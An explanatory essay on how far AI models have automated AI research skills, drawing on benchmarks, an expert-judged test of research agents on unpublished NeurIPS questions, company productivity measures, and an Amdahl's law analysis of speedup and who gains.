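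*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison with research taste. The researchers collected 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts, including which papers conferences accepted and which won prizes. They tried to predict these judgements from written criteria and, separately, with a model trained directly on the texts and judgements. Written criteria captured at least 85 per cent of the predictable preferences in fields such as software, but only 61 to 85 per cent in a group of fields that included peer review. The trained models had learned something about good papers that the criteria missed.

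Spangher's team avoids calling this tacit knowledge. A model that can predict what reviewers like also may not be able to predict which experiments will work. The gap was larger where more people took part in a judgement, which fits Collins's idea that communities hold this kind of knowledge, although the models learned some of it without being part of a community.

Models may also help people write down know-how. In a study of mathematics tutoring, *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), language models worked out experts' methods from their conversations. Novices learned more from these descriptions than from the experts' own explanations. The result suggests that some knowledge stays unwritten only because experts aren't aware of their own methods, though tutoring is much easier to observe than research.

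### From rerunning papers to beating a score

Repeating existing work is the easiest research skill to test. CORE-Bench gives an AI system a published paper's data and code and requires it to repeat the analysis and check that the results match. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproduction is easier with the original data and code, and Gundersen's team of human researchers had also usually succeeded when they had both. PaperBench, from 2025, is closer to Raff's task, because the agent has to write the code for a paper's experiments itself.

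In other tests, agents try to improve something that a computer can score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many of them. In one, a company reported that its agents had beaten a human baseline for training a small language model quickly. Agents suit this work because they can try hundreds of settings and keep whatever raises the score. Such trial and error is a real part of AI research, as the nine details in OpenAI's PPO code showed, but in these tests someone has already decided what to measure.

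Developers have also submitted AI-written papers for blind review. At a 2025 workshop, one of three papers written by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold. This is weak evidence of research ability because acceptance depends partly on chance. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the successes.

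### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis's team therefore designed a test with expert judges and no fixed score. They took questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was whether a model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by changing its parameters. The other was how to raise an alarm when changes in incoming data make a certain kind of model less accurate.

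The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They had six days, web access, rented chips and $3,000 to run the model. An author of each original paper helped review the agents' paper as if it had been submitted to the conference. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, fixed faulty chip set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to repair a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The agents' first ideas were also sensible and resembled those the human authors had started with.

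The agents went wrong when those ideas ran into difficulty. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, then claimed that no approach of the kind it had tried could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

A separate reviewing agent noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The research agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half their budget for running the model unspent. Kirgis and colleagues connect this to models' known weakness at questioning the premise of a request, much the same weakness that models showed on the goat puzzle.

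Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the team's leaders were also already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit. But the results did not simply confirm the team's expectations. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted beforehand that the agents would get stuck on technical errors, which was far too pessimistic.

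The team repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software. That agent found more realistic data but otherwise showed similar weaknesses, so the failures were not limited to one company's model. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Because stronger models have come out since, the experiment is better evidence of which skills are harder to automate than of how long they will stay harder to automate.

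It is also unclear how much frontier development needs research this open-ended. Agents that fail Kirgis's test could still speed up progress a great deal if most of it comes from improving known scores, but they may help much less if it depends on rare inventions like the transformer.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company based this claim on its own measurements. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports 3.1 days of agent work for each human workday, and warns that this shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

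People still decide what needs doing and agents do limited parts of the work, according to eWeek. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system would be able to set its own research questions.

Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to the company's own index. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The increase is probably too large to be an artefact of that, but what counts as leading a piece of work is partly a matter of opinion, and the company has an interest in the result.

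Another of Anthropic's measures comes closer to research taste. In research sessions, its best model chose a better next step than the human 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to gentic.news. However, choosing the next step in an existing project is a smaller decision than choosing the project. Anthropic still regarded people as better at deciding which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end, which is where Kirgis's agents went wrong.

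### Which skills have models taken over?

The evidence is strongest for the skills where success is easy to check.

| Skill | What models do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Most of it at Anthropic | Review it |
| Running experiments | Hundreds in a row, with little help | Set goals and budgets |
| Choosing what to try | Propose sensible first ideas and good next steps | Choose projects and abandon dead ends |
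| Judging a result | Find many of its faults | Decide which faults are fatal |

Automating only some of these skills limits how much faster research can go. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company describes this as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering:

overall speedup = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

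Here *p* is the share of the original working time that agents can speed up, and *s* is how many times faster they do that part.

| Share that agents speed up | Agents 10 times as fast | Agents take no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

If choosing and judging take a fifth of a researcher's time and agents can do neither, she would work only five times faster even if code and experiments were instant. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median reply was that the company's Mythos Preview model raised output about fourfold. Taken literally, that means agents had sped up at least three-quarters of the work. But such answers are guesses, and some of the extra output may be work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

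### Who gains from automated research

Suppose one researcher's ideas work 30 per cent of the time and another's 20 per cent. If each can test ten ideas a year by hand, the better one can expect one more success. If agents let each of them test a thousand, she can expect a hundred more. Her taste becomes far more valuable without improving, much as in the superstar effect. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks it is heading towards a similar scenario, in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 while people still set the direction.

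The same example also shows how compute could replace taste. An employer with 50% more chips could have the weaker researcher test 1,500 ideas and get the same 300 successes. This works only if the researcher has enough ideas and each test needs little compute. For experiments close to the size of a frontier model, laboratories would have to be much more selective. How much extra automated researchers would help without more chips depends on how well researchers and chips substitute for each other, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine.

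If models acquire research taste as well, the advantage shifts further towards the companies that own them. A star researcher can direct only so many projects and may leave for a rival, but a company could run a model with her skill on all its chips and keep using it after she left. In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, AI systems build their successors, and compute determines how fast AI progresses.

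The owner would also decide who else could use that skill. Kirgis's team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the ability of Claude Fable 5, its public version, to do frontier AI research. Universities can't hire away a model that a company keeps to itself, as they could once hope to do with a researcher. But files are easier to steal than people are to recruit, so if know-how does pass into models, a single leak could spread more of it than years of hiring.

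Automation could also make research taste scarcer by changing how people learn. Chuma and colleagues cite the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that results sometimes come from people who prompted an AI system and can't answer questions about what it found. They also cite an experiment in which programmers who learned a new software library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned it without. Junior AI researchers have usually developed their judgement by running experiments and finding out why they failed. If agents take over that work, laboratories may train fewer people who can tell the agents what to do. Today's experienced researchers would then become more valuable for a while, and their employers would have more reason to automate their judgement too.
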